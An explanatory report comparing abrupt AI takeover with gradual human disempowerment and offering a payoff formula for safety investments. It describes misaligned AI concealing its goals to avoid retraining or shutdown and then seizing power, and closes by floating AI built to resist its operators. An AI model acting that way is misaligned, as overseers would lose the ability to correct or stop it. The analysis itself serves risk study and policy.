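# Safety investments that help whether control over AI is lost abruptly or gradually

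## Two pictures of how control over AI could be lost

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that people could no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built, or the institutions that have come to run on them. Researchers, companies and governments who take this possibility seriously try to prevent it by funding technical research, government testing teams, oversight of the chips that AI needs, and emergency plans. But they disagree about what the loss would look like. Some expect misaligned machines to seize power suddenly, while others expect work, money and decisions to pass to machines so slowly that no one could say when control was lost. This disagreement matters for deciding what to fund, because a measure that would stop a sudden takeover may do nothing about a slow transfer.

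In this report, *abrupt loss of control* means that humans lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems within a short period, through a recognisable event such as a takeover. *Gradual loss of control* means that human influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinks step by step as AI replaces people in them, with no decisive event. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of "loss of control" and found that they differ on how capable the AI would have to be and on whether people could ever regain control. Their own scale runs from easily contained mishaps to human extinction. It leaves out the slow disempowerment of humanity, which they considered too uncertain to place.

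### The abrupt picture

The abrupt picture starts from a problem of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Two claims, both associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explain why a misaligned system, one that pursues other goals, might be dangerous. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system's intelligence does not limit its goals, so a very capable system could have a trivial or harmful one. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Bostrom's example, which Kasirzadeh (2024) uses as her standard case in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills humans, without malice, because they might turn it off and their bodies contain atoms it could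 use.

The first step from there to catastrophe is a gain in capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) ties the abrupt picture to a "fast takeoff", in which a system reaches superintelligence quickly, perhaps by improving itself. The second step is concealment. A system that has goals its developers would want to change, and understands its situation well enough, has an instrumental reason to behave well while they can still retrain it or shut it down. Good behaviour under observation would then be weak evidence of good goals. Chin's historical comparison is the Chilean coup of 1973. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had raised its vote from 36 to 44 percent. He could do little to stop the military from defecting, and seventeen years of dictatorship followed.

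The system then seizes control, and Kasirzadeh argues that a feedback loop would stop people from taking it back. Computing resources make the system more capable, greater capability helps it acquire more resources, and each round leaves outsiders with fewer ways to intervene. She sees nothing that would limit a superintelligent system with access to factories, energy grids and financial networks in the way that starvation limits predators that eat all their prey.

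The weak point of this picture is its lack of physical detail. Chin notes that its defenders usually argue that takeover follows by default from a few assumptions, and leave the concrete steps open. His own pathway, in which a superintelligent system creates bioweapons and builds drones, comes from a work of fiction. The picture offers little independent evidence to persuade someone who doubts the fast takeoff or doubts that a system could hide its aims for long. However, it describes a short chain, and a measure that reliably breaks any one link breaks the whole chain.

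### The gradual picture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start instead by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. They argue that this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems have never been able to run without people. This second kind of influence is hard to notice because we have never seen what happens without it.

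In the economy, firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because firms need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP in the United States, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI came to do nearly all of that work more cheaply, wages would largely disappear, and firms would lose most of their reason to care what people want. This could happen without any owner or manager wanting it, because a company that keeps a human in every decision would lose business to a faster rival that does not. Workers would also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and the resulting shortage of trained people would make AI even more attractive to firms.

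Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher end point. In the milder one, people stay comfortable and may be richer than today, but a shrinking share of economic decisions involves them. In the harsher one, AI-run industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy appears to be booming.

The argument about states is similar. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to educate their populations and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to do either. The closest existing evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Soldiers and police are a further check on governments, since they can refuse orders or stand aside while others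 overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove this check. In culture, ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined those people tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce ideas and pass them on to one another, that limit on how harmful an idea can become no longer holds.

A healthy state could repair a failing economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying every citizen an income so that people can buy things again. But citizens would then depend on the state for their livelihood just when it had stopped depending on them for revenue, so they would lose leverage to the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and they find the same problem when a government regulates culture to protect people from AI-driven manipulation. They conclude that humans could irreversibly lose influence over the economy, culture and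 the state together, and in the worst case die out.

The paper reasons about mechanisms and contains no measurement showing that the process is under way. Its own figure for labour's share of income, stable for over a century, suggests that the process had not yet affected the most important aggregate. The comparison with rentier states supports only the link between taxation and accountability, and only as a tendency. Still, it is hard to dismiss the main claim that if institutions treat people well partly because they need them, then a technology that ends that need is a reason to worry even when it works perfectly.

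### Two meanings of "gradual"

Kasirzadeh's contrast between *decisive* and *accumulative* risk resembles the distinction between abrupt and gradual loss of control. The two risks differ in where the disturbance comes from, how it spreads, and how the catastrophe develops. In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system affects almost everything at once, and the catastrophe accelerates in one direction from the start. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each cause local trouble in particular clusters of institutions, and the damage travels along the connections between them. These disruptions interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger produces a collapse that it cannot reverse.

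Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has polluted public debate, household devices have become entry points for attackers, and surveillance has become routine in democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

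In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, society may keep functioning throughout. GDP rises, crime may fall and elections continue, but none of this depends on people any longer. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, civilisation collapses and neither humans nor machines end up in control of what remains. By the definitions given above, her path has gradual causes and an abrupt ending. The two scenarios are easy to confuse. Chin defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh does, with a critical event at the end, but then charts a pathway without one, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live.

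Backup power and manual procedures might well save the people in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they would do little for citizens whose government runs smoothly and no longer needs them. Kasirzadeh's own lesson is about how governments should organise oversight, which is relevant to how to test an investment.

### Whether any system has to be misaligned

The most important difference between the two pictures for funding decisions is whether they require a misaligned AI system, rather than how fast control is lost. The abrupt picture requires at least one, since without it nobody attempts the takeover. The gradual picture requires none, and Kulveit and colleagues state that the drift can occur while each AI system does exactly what its local instructions specify.

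Suppose a freight company asks its AI system to cut costs. The system does so honestly and well, and the company lets its dispatchers go. Its competitors do the same. A ministry asks another system to draft clearer regulations faster, gets them, and stops hiring drafters. Each user gets what they asked for, and an auditor checking any one of these systems for hidden goals would find none. The loss of human influence is visible only when these changes are considered together, and no person or system aimed for it.

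Aligned systems might let people see the problem and ask for help with it, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. But a delegate that serves one person faithfully does not by itself solve a problem of coordination among millions. The dispatcher's AI system can advise her to retrain or join a union, but it cannot make the competing freight companies keep their staff. So perfect success at aligning individual systems would remove the main cause of an abrupt loss of control but might do almost nothing to prevent a gradual one.

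### Mixed paths

The two pictures can also combine, most likely with slow dependence making a later seizure easier. Stix and colleagues describe this with the idea of a *state of vulnerability*, in which some highly capable AI system has, or could get, enough access and authority to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. Companies and governments create this state themselves because they benefit from using AI in military planning, critical infrastructure or AI research, and they benefit more when the system can act without asking. Each extension of the system's permissions may be sensible, but together they create the vulnerability, and the event that triggers a loss of control can come later.

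The two possible triggers for a loss of control are misalignment and what Stix and colleagues call *pure malfunction*, a failure that has nothing to do with the system's goals. They therefore think that solving alignment would not make a state of vulnerability safe. They also argue that once society is in such a state, most pathways eventually end in a loss of control. They base this on a theoretical mapping of possible futures and explicitly decline to estimate how likely particular scenarios are. The argument here rests only on the weaker claim that the damage a misaligned system could do depends heavily on how much control people had already handed over.

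Kulveit and colleagues' account of states fits this well. A system that tried to seize power today would have to get past many people who can refuse to cooperate, unplug machines or report what they see. Far fewer such people remain in a country that has automated its police, army and civil service. Human conspirators would also face less resistance there. If they succeeded, the result would be power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control over others through AI.

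Chin offers a small precedent for slow entrenchment followed by a sudden event. On 6 May 2010, a single large sell order, amplified by high-frequency trading algorithms, wiped almost a trillion dollars off American share values within minutes. The crash was made possible by a shift to automated trading that had taken years. Prices rebounded within half an hour, so the episode illustrates how a fragile system fails, but it is not an example of an irreversible failure.

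### Would people let it happen?

The most direct criticism of the gradual picture is *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026), which argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides into catastrophe without resisting. Jedlička objects that the feedback loops they describe only reinforce the danger. He also objects that they treat the public as onlookers, although technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. Finally, he says they assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, the European Union and China already govern it differently.

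Jedlička expects branching paths rather than a smooth slide. Anti-AI movements might form, as might blocs of people who depend on AI for their livelihoods and defend it. He proposes the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in social life caused by people's expectation of superhuman AI, possibly before any such AI exists. The break could redirect or stop AI development.

His charges against the two papers are too strong as he states them. Kasirzadeh's curve of rising risk zigzags, and she explains the dips as local recoveries. She also describes a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the escalation, which implies that it can for a while. In her scenario, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Her world is also divided, with rival American-led and China-centred blocs running separate technological and financial systems. Kulveit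 and colleagues ask whether humans would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". They discuss protest and revolution and argue that an automated security apparatus could pre-empt both. They also consider countries that hold back from AI, and fear that those countries would lose ground to the ones that do not.

A narrower criticism, about timing, still holds. The argument that revolt would fail assumes that the state has already automated its police and army, but anger over lost jobs could arrive long before that, while soldiers are still human and strikes still do damage. Kulveit and colleagues say little about this middle period, when people are losing influence but still have plenty of it. Kasirzadeh includes resistance in her scenario, but it always worsens the crisis, and neither account explains why no counter-movement succeeds.

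Jedlička's own precedents do not show that one would. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that suppressed unrest can entrench the existing order for decades. He also concedes that takeover attempts could happen regardless of public debate, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an eruption interrupts them. His critique is therefore a reason to expect the gradual process to be contested and uneven across countries, but not to discard the gradual picture. It is also a reason to expect that money spent early, while people still have leverage, could buy more than the same money spent late.

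### What the pace of progress can settle

AI capabilities have continued to rise quickly in 2026, but the speed of progress is only limited evidence about which picture is likelier. A true fast takeoff would favour the abrupt picture, because it would leave institutions little time to drift. But tests of what AI systems can do measure capability, the first link of the abrupt chain, and don't show whether a capable system would conceal its aims or could carry out a seizure. (The 2026 incidents involving AI agents, discussed under information sharing, are more relevant to those questions.) Fast progress isn't evidence against the gradual picture either. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, and better systems would replace workers and officials sooner. Stix and colleagues expect pressure to hand over authority to grow along with capability.

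Other measurements would distinguish better between the two pictures. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to follow. Without such data, the probabilities people assign to the two pictures remain personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote one of the starkest, from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that, once AI reaches general human-level ability, humanity will gradually cede control to it in a way that ends in extinction. Others who study the same trends would put the chance far lower, and the trends do not settle which estimate is right.

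## How to test an investment against both pictures

Many safety measures take years to prepare, so funders cannot wait to see which picture is right. But they can work out what a measure would do under each picture, and then how likely the abrupt picture would have to be for the measure to be worth funding. The calculation is short, and people who disagree about what is coming will often get the same answer.

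### The payoff formula

Let *p* be the probability that a loss of control, if it comes, is abrupt, so that 1 − *p* is the probability that it is gradual. Let *a* be the percentage by which a measure cuts the risk of an abrupt loss, and *g* the percentage by which it cuts the risk of a gradual one. Either figure is negative if the measure raises the risk. The expected value of the measure is then

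*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *g*

This is the percentage by which the measure cuts the total risk of losing control. The formula does not include the size of that risk, so someone who puts the chance of losing control at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can agree on which measures help and how they rank, although the first person would pay much less for any of them.

An investment is *robust* if *a* and *g* are both positive. It is *one-sided* if one is positive and the other close to zero, and it *backfires* if one is positive and the other negative.

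The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives an example of a one-sided safeguard in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. A serious accident might alarm the public enough to bring about a ban on powerful AI, which would help against a sudden takeover. This safeguard would help less against the slow weakening of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes, because connected systems often absorb shocks until they are close to a tipping point. Vredenburgh compares this to banking, where decades of deregulation let banks hold less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules. A plan that relies on warning accidents therefore has a positive *a* and a *g* near zero.

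In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Their two futures differ in how powerful AI becomes rather than in how people lose control, but the same kind of argument applies.

If a path is mixed, with slow dependence ending in a seizure of power, the case counts as abrupt. Part of the value of a measure that slows the handover of authority therefore falls under *a*. The figures should also account for risk that returns by another route. People who defeat an attempted takeover may still lose control slowly afterwards, so *a* should count only the risk that a measure removes permanently.

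### Break-even probability and paired measures

In this invented example, a government considers a shutdown power that would let officials switch off any AI data centre at once. The power would cut the risk of an abrupt loss of control by 6 percent (*a* = +6). It would also raise the risk of a gradual loss by 3 percent (*g* = −3), because it would give officials a lasting hold over everyone who depends on AI. Its expected value is 6*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 9*p* − 3, which is zero when *p* equals 1/3, the *break-even probability*. For any measure that backfires, the break-even probability is −*g* / (*a* − *g*).

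A funder can use this result without knowing *p* exactly. Someone who puts *p* at 40 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent should both support the shutdown power, and would disagree only about how much good it would do.

A second invented measure, an access programme, gives courts, small firms and citizens' groups the use of capable AI systems. It makes a dangerous system slightly easier to obtain (*a* = −1) but keeps influence more widely spread (*g* = +4), so it is worth having whenever *p* is below 4/5. Each measure does harm under one picture, but if their effects add, the pair is worth +5 under the abrupt picture and +1 under the gradual one.

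| Probability of the abrupt picture | Shutdown power alone | Access programme alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| 0.9 | +5.1 | −0.5 | +4.6 |

If *p* is between 1/3 and 4/5, the pair is worth more than either measure alone. Outside that range, a funder would do better to drop one measure, but the pair has positive value for any *p*.

The effects may not add, however. If the access programme puts copies of powerful models on thousands of private computers, officials can no longer stop a dangerous system by switching off data centres, and the shutdown power loses much of its +6. A parliament might also pass the shutdown power and then never fund the access programme. If the chance that the programme follows is *q*, the pair's payoff under the gradual picture is −3 + 4*q*. This is positive only if *q* is above 3/4, so a promise to add the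 safeguard later is worth little unless it is very credible.

### Lead time

A measure protects nobody until it works. *Lead time*, the time between the decision to fund a measure and the point at which it works, enters the formula as a discount on each payoff. If *r* is the chance that the measure is ready before an abrupt loss of control, and *s* the chance that it is ready in time to affect a gradual one, the expected value becomes

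*p* · *r* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *s* · *g*

Suppose the shutdown power needs a new law and new equipment, so that *r* is only 0.25 while *s* is 0.9. Its payoffs shrink from +6 and −3 to +1.5 and −2.7, and its break-even probability rises from 1/3 to about 64 percent. Someone who thinks the two pictures equally likely should now oppose it. The delay removes most of the benefit but little of the harm, because a gradual loss of control leaves plenty of time for the harm to happen.

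If the access programme faces the same delays, the pair is still robust, with payoffs of +1.25 and +0.9. But if the programme has only an even chance of arriving in time to affect a gradual loss, the pair's payoff under the gradual picture falls to −0.7.

Lead time can also change which of two robust measures is better. For example, a slow measure might be worth +5 if control is lost abruptly and +4 if it is lost gradually, while a quick one works immediately and is worth +2 in either case. Ignoring lead times, the slow measure is better at every value of *p*. But if the slow measure has only a 20 percent chance of being ready for an abrupt loss and an 80 percent chance for a gradual one, its values fall to +1 and +3.2, and it is better only if *p* is below about 55 percent. A gradual loss has no single deadline, so in that case *s* is better understood as the share of the benefit that is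 left when the measure starts to work.

Lead times can be long. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock argue that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. *AI Preparedness* (2026), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that companies building data centres in the European Union can wait more than 48 months for permits.

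The values of *r* and *s* depend on when work starts, and each year of delay usually lowers *r* faster than *s*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) shows why timing matters. It describes a series of exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants, led by a simulated National Security Advisor, respond to an acute national crisis involving advanced AI. People in that position can use only what already exists when the crisis begins.

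### Earlier searches for measures that hold across futures

Policy analysts use *Robust Decision Making* to find plans that do acceptably well in many possible futures, rather than the plan that does best in the most likely one. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using it for AI, and warns that without it, people may be unable to agree on their assumptions and so do nothing, or may plan confidently for one future and be unprepared for another.

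The best-known attempt to find common measures for AI brought together two teams with opposed forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and the other forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, once it automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread at the pace of electricity or the internet. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both teams looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), which both teams edited until it represented their views.

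The essay lists eleven points of agreement, five mainly about the course of AI progress and six that bear on policy. Both teams would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They want independent audits, more expertise in government and monitoring for secret, rapid improvement of AI by AI. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They still disagree about how much depends on alignment. Kokotajlo's team expects other means of control to fail as systems become superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other means more.

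The two teams disagree about the speed of AI progress, but a measure that suits both fast and slow progress may still fail under one of the two pictures of lost control. For example, both teams support economic diffusion. The essay defends it because it brings benefits, teaches people about AI and helps defenders against cyberattacks, though it doesn't recommend putting AI everywhere as fast as possible. But on Kulveit and colleagues' account, diffusion is how people lose their influence, so a measure that both teams endorse could have a negative *g*.

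The rule against AI control of critical systems does better because it denies a misaligned system a means of seizing power and also keeps people necessary. Still, Kokotajlo's team thinks it may make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that their systems are aligned or under adequate control, a condition that addresses only the abrupt picture.

Winter and Bullock also plan for uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will have to oversee it, and that governments need years to prepare. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on information, staff and flexible legal powers. They argue that this spending would be justified even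 if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, because of what is at stake in the remaining 5 percent.

That argument fails if an unneeded measure does harm rather than just wasting resources. If a measure does damage in the 95 percent of cases where it is not needed, its benefit in the other 5 percent must be more than 19 times the damage. Winter and Bullock accept the general point and warn against counterproductive interventions. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to entrench itself, although they think a real emergency might call for exactly such powers. They are in effect checking whether a measure would help or harm in a future other than the one it was designed for.

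CFG ran the most systematic search, using five scenarios: AI progress slows, a few companies dominate, AI automates its own improvement, the United States and China enter an arms race, and countries cooperate. Seven staff members independently scored more than forty policies for urgency, political tractability and difficulty. They also noted where each policy would be especially valuable or could do harm, and each voted for a top ten. CFG flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more of them saw serious downsides in some scenario. It kept twenty policies, including AI expertise in government, safety research and tax reform to prepare for a loss of revenue from wages.

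CFG measured Europe's strategic position, which can improve while the risk of losing control rises. More European data centres might help Europe in all five scenarios and still speed up the replacement of people. The tax reform is the policy closest to the gradual picture, since CFG warns that automation could erode the material basis of political participation. CFG also warns that its policies work as a system and that adopting only some of them may not bring partial results. Its evaluators nevertheless scored each policy separately, and CFG lists the missing interactions as a limitation. Assuming that the effects of paired measures add up ignores interactions too.

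RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) approach the problem through international security in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They start from the polarised debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a form of coexistence in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build that coexistence. Yuan (2026), introducing the paper to Chinese readers for Fudan University, stresses its claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures in which they lose the capacity for self-determination.

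Human agency is a good goal because people lose it under both pictures, but a funder would still have to work out which measures protect it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) come closer to specific measures in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and they worry mainly about military aggression and escalation.

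Support from these exercises is therefore only indirect evidence that a measure works against both a takeover and a slow loss of influence. It shows that people with different expectations about the speed of progress or geopolitics favour the measure, but those expectations don't settle how control would be lost. Either outcome could follow from fast progress or happen in a world of rival powers.

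Kasirzadeh is the exception, because she varies how catastrophe comes about. She recommends central control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. Her tiered framework combines the two approaches.

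In terms of the formula, each measure in this pair covers what the other misses. Kasirzadeh derives the pairing from the structure of the two risks and does not score it. She treats the tiers as complementary but does not settle whether central control would itself concentrate power, which would make its *g* negative. Monitoring for mounting disruption might also miss the problem in a society that runs smoothly without its people.

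### Weak measures that nobody opposes

People with opposed forecasts may all support a measure because it requires little and threatens nobody's plans, so a list that has to satisfy them all will tend to fill up with weak measures. The earlier exercises give some grounds for this suspicion. Winter and Bullock recommend their proposals partly because the proposals are politically realistic and would barely burden AI companies. CFG favoured tractable policies, and concedes that its list may omit important ones that face prohibitive political barriers.

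This is a good reason to distrust consensus as a test. The formula also depends on the size of a measure's effect as well as its sign, so a measure worth +0.1 under both pictures is robust but hardly worth funding. A strong measure that backfires under one picture can still belong in a portfolio if it is paired with another that offsets the harm. Together, the shutdown power and the access programme are worth at least as much as a measure that scores +1 under both pictures, whatever *p* is, although a committee that required unanimity might reject each of them separately.

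Robust measures can also be hard to adopt. CFG kept its tax reform and a unified European capital market although it rated both low on tractability and high on difficulty. Keeping AI out of critical systems would be hard too, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that organisations with a human in every decision lose ground to faster rivals. A measure may also look weak only because it consists of many small parts. Narayanan and Kapoor defend such measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* and call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

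### The case for specialising

A funder who is justifiably confident in one picture should specialise in it. At *p* = 0.9, the shutdown power alone is worth 5.1, while the shutdown power and the access programme together are worth 4.6. By adding the programme, she would give up half a point to insure against a future she does not expect.

It is hard to see what would justify such confidence at present. The physical steps of a takeover remain vague, and Jedlička disputes the assumption that people would let a gradual loss of control continue. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible and concludes that governance cannot rest on probability estimates alone. A modest drop in confidence would change the funder's decision. At *p* = 0.7, the access programme is worth +0.5 to her, so she should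 pay for both.

Governments also have to act for people who disagree. Suppose one minister puts *p* at 0.9 and another at 0.2. Each would veto the other's preferred measure, because by their own estimates it does harm. The pair is worth 4.6 to the first minister and 1.8 to the second, so they can adopt it without agreeing on *p*. A search for robustness can in this way avoid the gridlock that *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes.

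Not every researcher or charity needs to work on both pictures. Because expertise takes time to build, an organisation that knows one problem well will often do more good by staying with it. The balance matters across the whole portfolio, and a specialist can contribute to it as long as someone else funds work on the other picture. Returns also tend to diminish, so the first million spent on a neglected problem may achieve more than the hundredth million spent on a popular one. If nearly all the money goes to one picture, even someone fairly confident in it may find better value in funding the other.

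### Guesswork in the payoffs

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure *a* or *g*, and a wrong sign would make a backfiring measure look robust. CFG's scores are the judgements of seven colleagues, and CFG calls them indicative. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports their view that estimates of AI risk have no foundation like the actuarial data behind insurance prices. The summary also says that they identify a class of measures that help whatever course AI takes, so they evidently think they can judge the direction of some effects without putting a probability on the futures.

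Rough ranges are sometimes enough. Suppose evaluators can only place the shutdown power's *a* between +2 and +6 and its *g* between −3 and +1. In the worst case, with *a* = +2 and *g* = −3, the break-even probability is 60 percent. Anyone who puts *p* higher than that can support the measure without knowing more. For everyone else, the decision depends on how much harm the measure would do under the gradual picture, so they should fund research on that question first. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* gives another reason to fund such research. Better concepts and measurements reduce the risk of both overreaction and inaction, so they are useful even if people never lose control.

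Vredenburgh raises a harder problem, which better data would not solve. Under the *precautionary principle*, decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Whether the principle applies depends on how many decisions they consider together. Putting one more AI system in one more hospital adds almost no risk and may do a great deal of good, so the principle permits it and may even require it. Thousands of such decisions together may carry a serious risk, which would call for caution. Because these two ways of counting lead to opposite conclusions, Vredenburgh argues that a robustness principle cannot settle the matter.

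The payoffs *a* and *g* are open to the same objection, so evaluators have to choose the scope before they estimate anything. For a safety investment, they should assess the whole programme, applied to every system it would cover for as long as it runs. For example, they should judge a rule that ministries must keep enough trained staff to work without AI by its effect on all ministries over decades, not on one office this year. Using this scope makes the estimates consistent, but officials may still judge decisions one at a time. Vredenburgh expects politicians to prefer that narrow view, as they have with climate change. This would distort the comparison between the two pictures. Officials would still see some abrupt risk, because a single deployment can occasionally let a misaligned system escape, but they would miss almost all the gradual risk, because replacing one person with a machine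 makes no noticeable difference.

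## Alignment and interpretability research

The case for funding alignment research is strongest if the danger is a sudden takeover. The same is true of interpretability research, which tries to infer a model's goals from its internal activity. Their value is less clear if control is lost gradually, and alignment might even do some harm in that case.

### What successful alignment would remove

Successful alignment would remove the motive for a takeover, even in systems too capable to contain by force. But it would have to be nearly universal, because a single misaligned system with enough access could take over. Suppose ten developers each run a system with an independent 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned. The chance that at least one system is misaligned is then about 65 percent. A method that cuts each developer's risk to 1 percent lowers the overall chance to about 10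 percent if all ten use it, but only to about 18 percent if one does not. A funder might do more good by making a known method cheap enough for the last developer to adopt than by refining it for the other nine.

The research is also far from finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI behaviour that undermines human control is now a major practical obstacle to safety testing. Developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which makes the oversight itself harder for people to verify. (Handing alignment research to AI systems, discussed under delegation, raises the same difficulty.)

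If the danger is a gradual loss of control, alignment is necessary but not sufficient. A tax office might have an AI system that answers every query honestly and audits every return fairly. Because the system works well, the office needs fewer inspectors each year, until hardly any are left. The public then loses a protection, because a later government that wants to harass its opponents through their tax returns no longer has to persuade several thousand inspectors to go along with it.

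Alignment is still necessary because most remedies for a gradual loss of control would run on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better forecasting tools, faster democratic processes and AI delegates for citizens, and a misaligned system could corrupt any of these. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for leaving the gradual problem until later because a takeover may leave no time to respond. It argues that people will understand a gradual loss better as it unfolds and can use powerful AI to deal with it, provided the AI is not severely misaligned. It adds that people would have an enormous incentive to fix the problem if everyone were losing power.

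The argument about timing is a good reason to put alignment first. The argument about incentives is weaker, because people can want to fix a problem without being able to. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people have the strongest reason to act when they have already lost the wages, votes and jobs that would have let them do so.

### Whether safer systems spread faster

Alignment research could make a gradual loss of control more likely. Firms hesitate to hand work to AI systems they don't trust, so if research resolves their concerns, they will replace people with machines sooner. The *Singapore Consensus* names reliability and security concerns as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, and presents progress on them as a way to speed up innovation as well as a safeguard.

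How much safety research speeds up the adoption of AI depends on the kind of research. Work on agents that finish their tasks, stay within their permissions and ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page would reassure business customers most. But companies that sell AI already have strong reasons to fund that work, so a charity or ministry that funds it probably changes the pace of adoption very little. A method for detecting a model that behaves well for years while concealing its aims would increase sales much less, because few customers are holding back for fear of that. Research of this second kind most needs outside money, and it also has the smallest effect on adoption.

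Even if the effect is real, it would have to be large to overturn the case for alignment research. Suppose a research programme cuts the risk of an abrupt loss of control by 10 percent and raises the risk of a gradual one by 1 percent. Under the payoff formula, its break-even probability is 1/11, so anyone who gives the abrupt picture more than about a 9 percent chance should support it. If the harm were three times as large, the threshold would rise to 23 percent. These figures are invented, but based on them, faster adoption seems to be an objection mainly for people who almost rule out a takeover.

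### Obedience to the operator

A more troubling objection is that an aligned system, as most researchers use the word, tries to do whatever its operators want. A very capable one would give its operators great power and would not resist if they abused it. A law could restrict how a president uses such a system, but the system would still follow the president's orders, so other people would have to enforce the law against someone far more powerful than they are.

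Bostrom distinguishes *transition risks*, which arise while the world moves from one condition to another, from *state risks*, which last as long as the condition does. Misalignment is mostly a transition risk, because it ends once developers know how to build aligned systems and do so. Obedient systems pose a state risk for as long as they exist, because operators and their intentions change. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that some operator used such a system to seize lasting power, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent.

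The abuse could be military aggression, or a dictatorship that uses surveillance against opponents at home and superior weapons against rivals abroad. It could also end with machines in charge, if a dictator gives the system more and more freedom to suppress threats and eventually finds that he cannot take that freedom back.

The yearly risk could fall if people use the uneventful years to build checks. One possible check is having several operators who restrain each other. This might prevent a world dictatorship, but each operator could still dominate the people in its own country. Deterrence between operators might also be less reliable than nuclear deterrence, because an AI attack could be covert and deniable, while a nuclear explosion is obvious to everyone.

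A more radical answer is for democracies to deliberately build systems that are not aligned with any operator. Such a system would protect people's rights and meet their needs over generations, somewhat like a constitutional court, and would resist anyone who tried to take it over.

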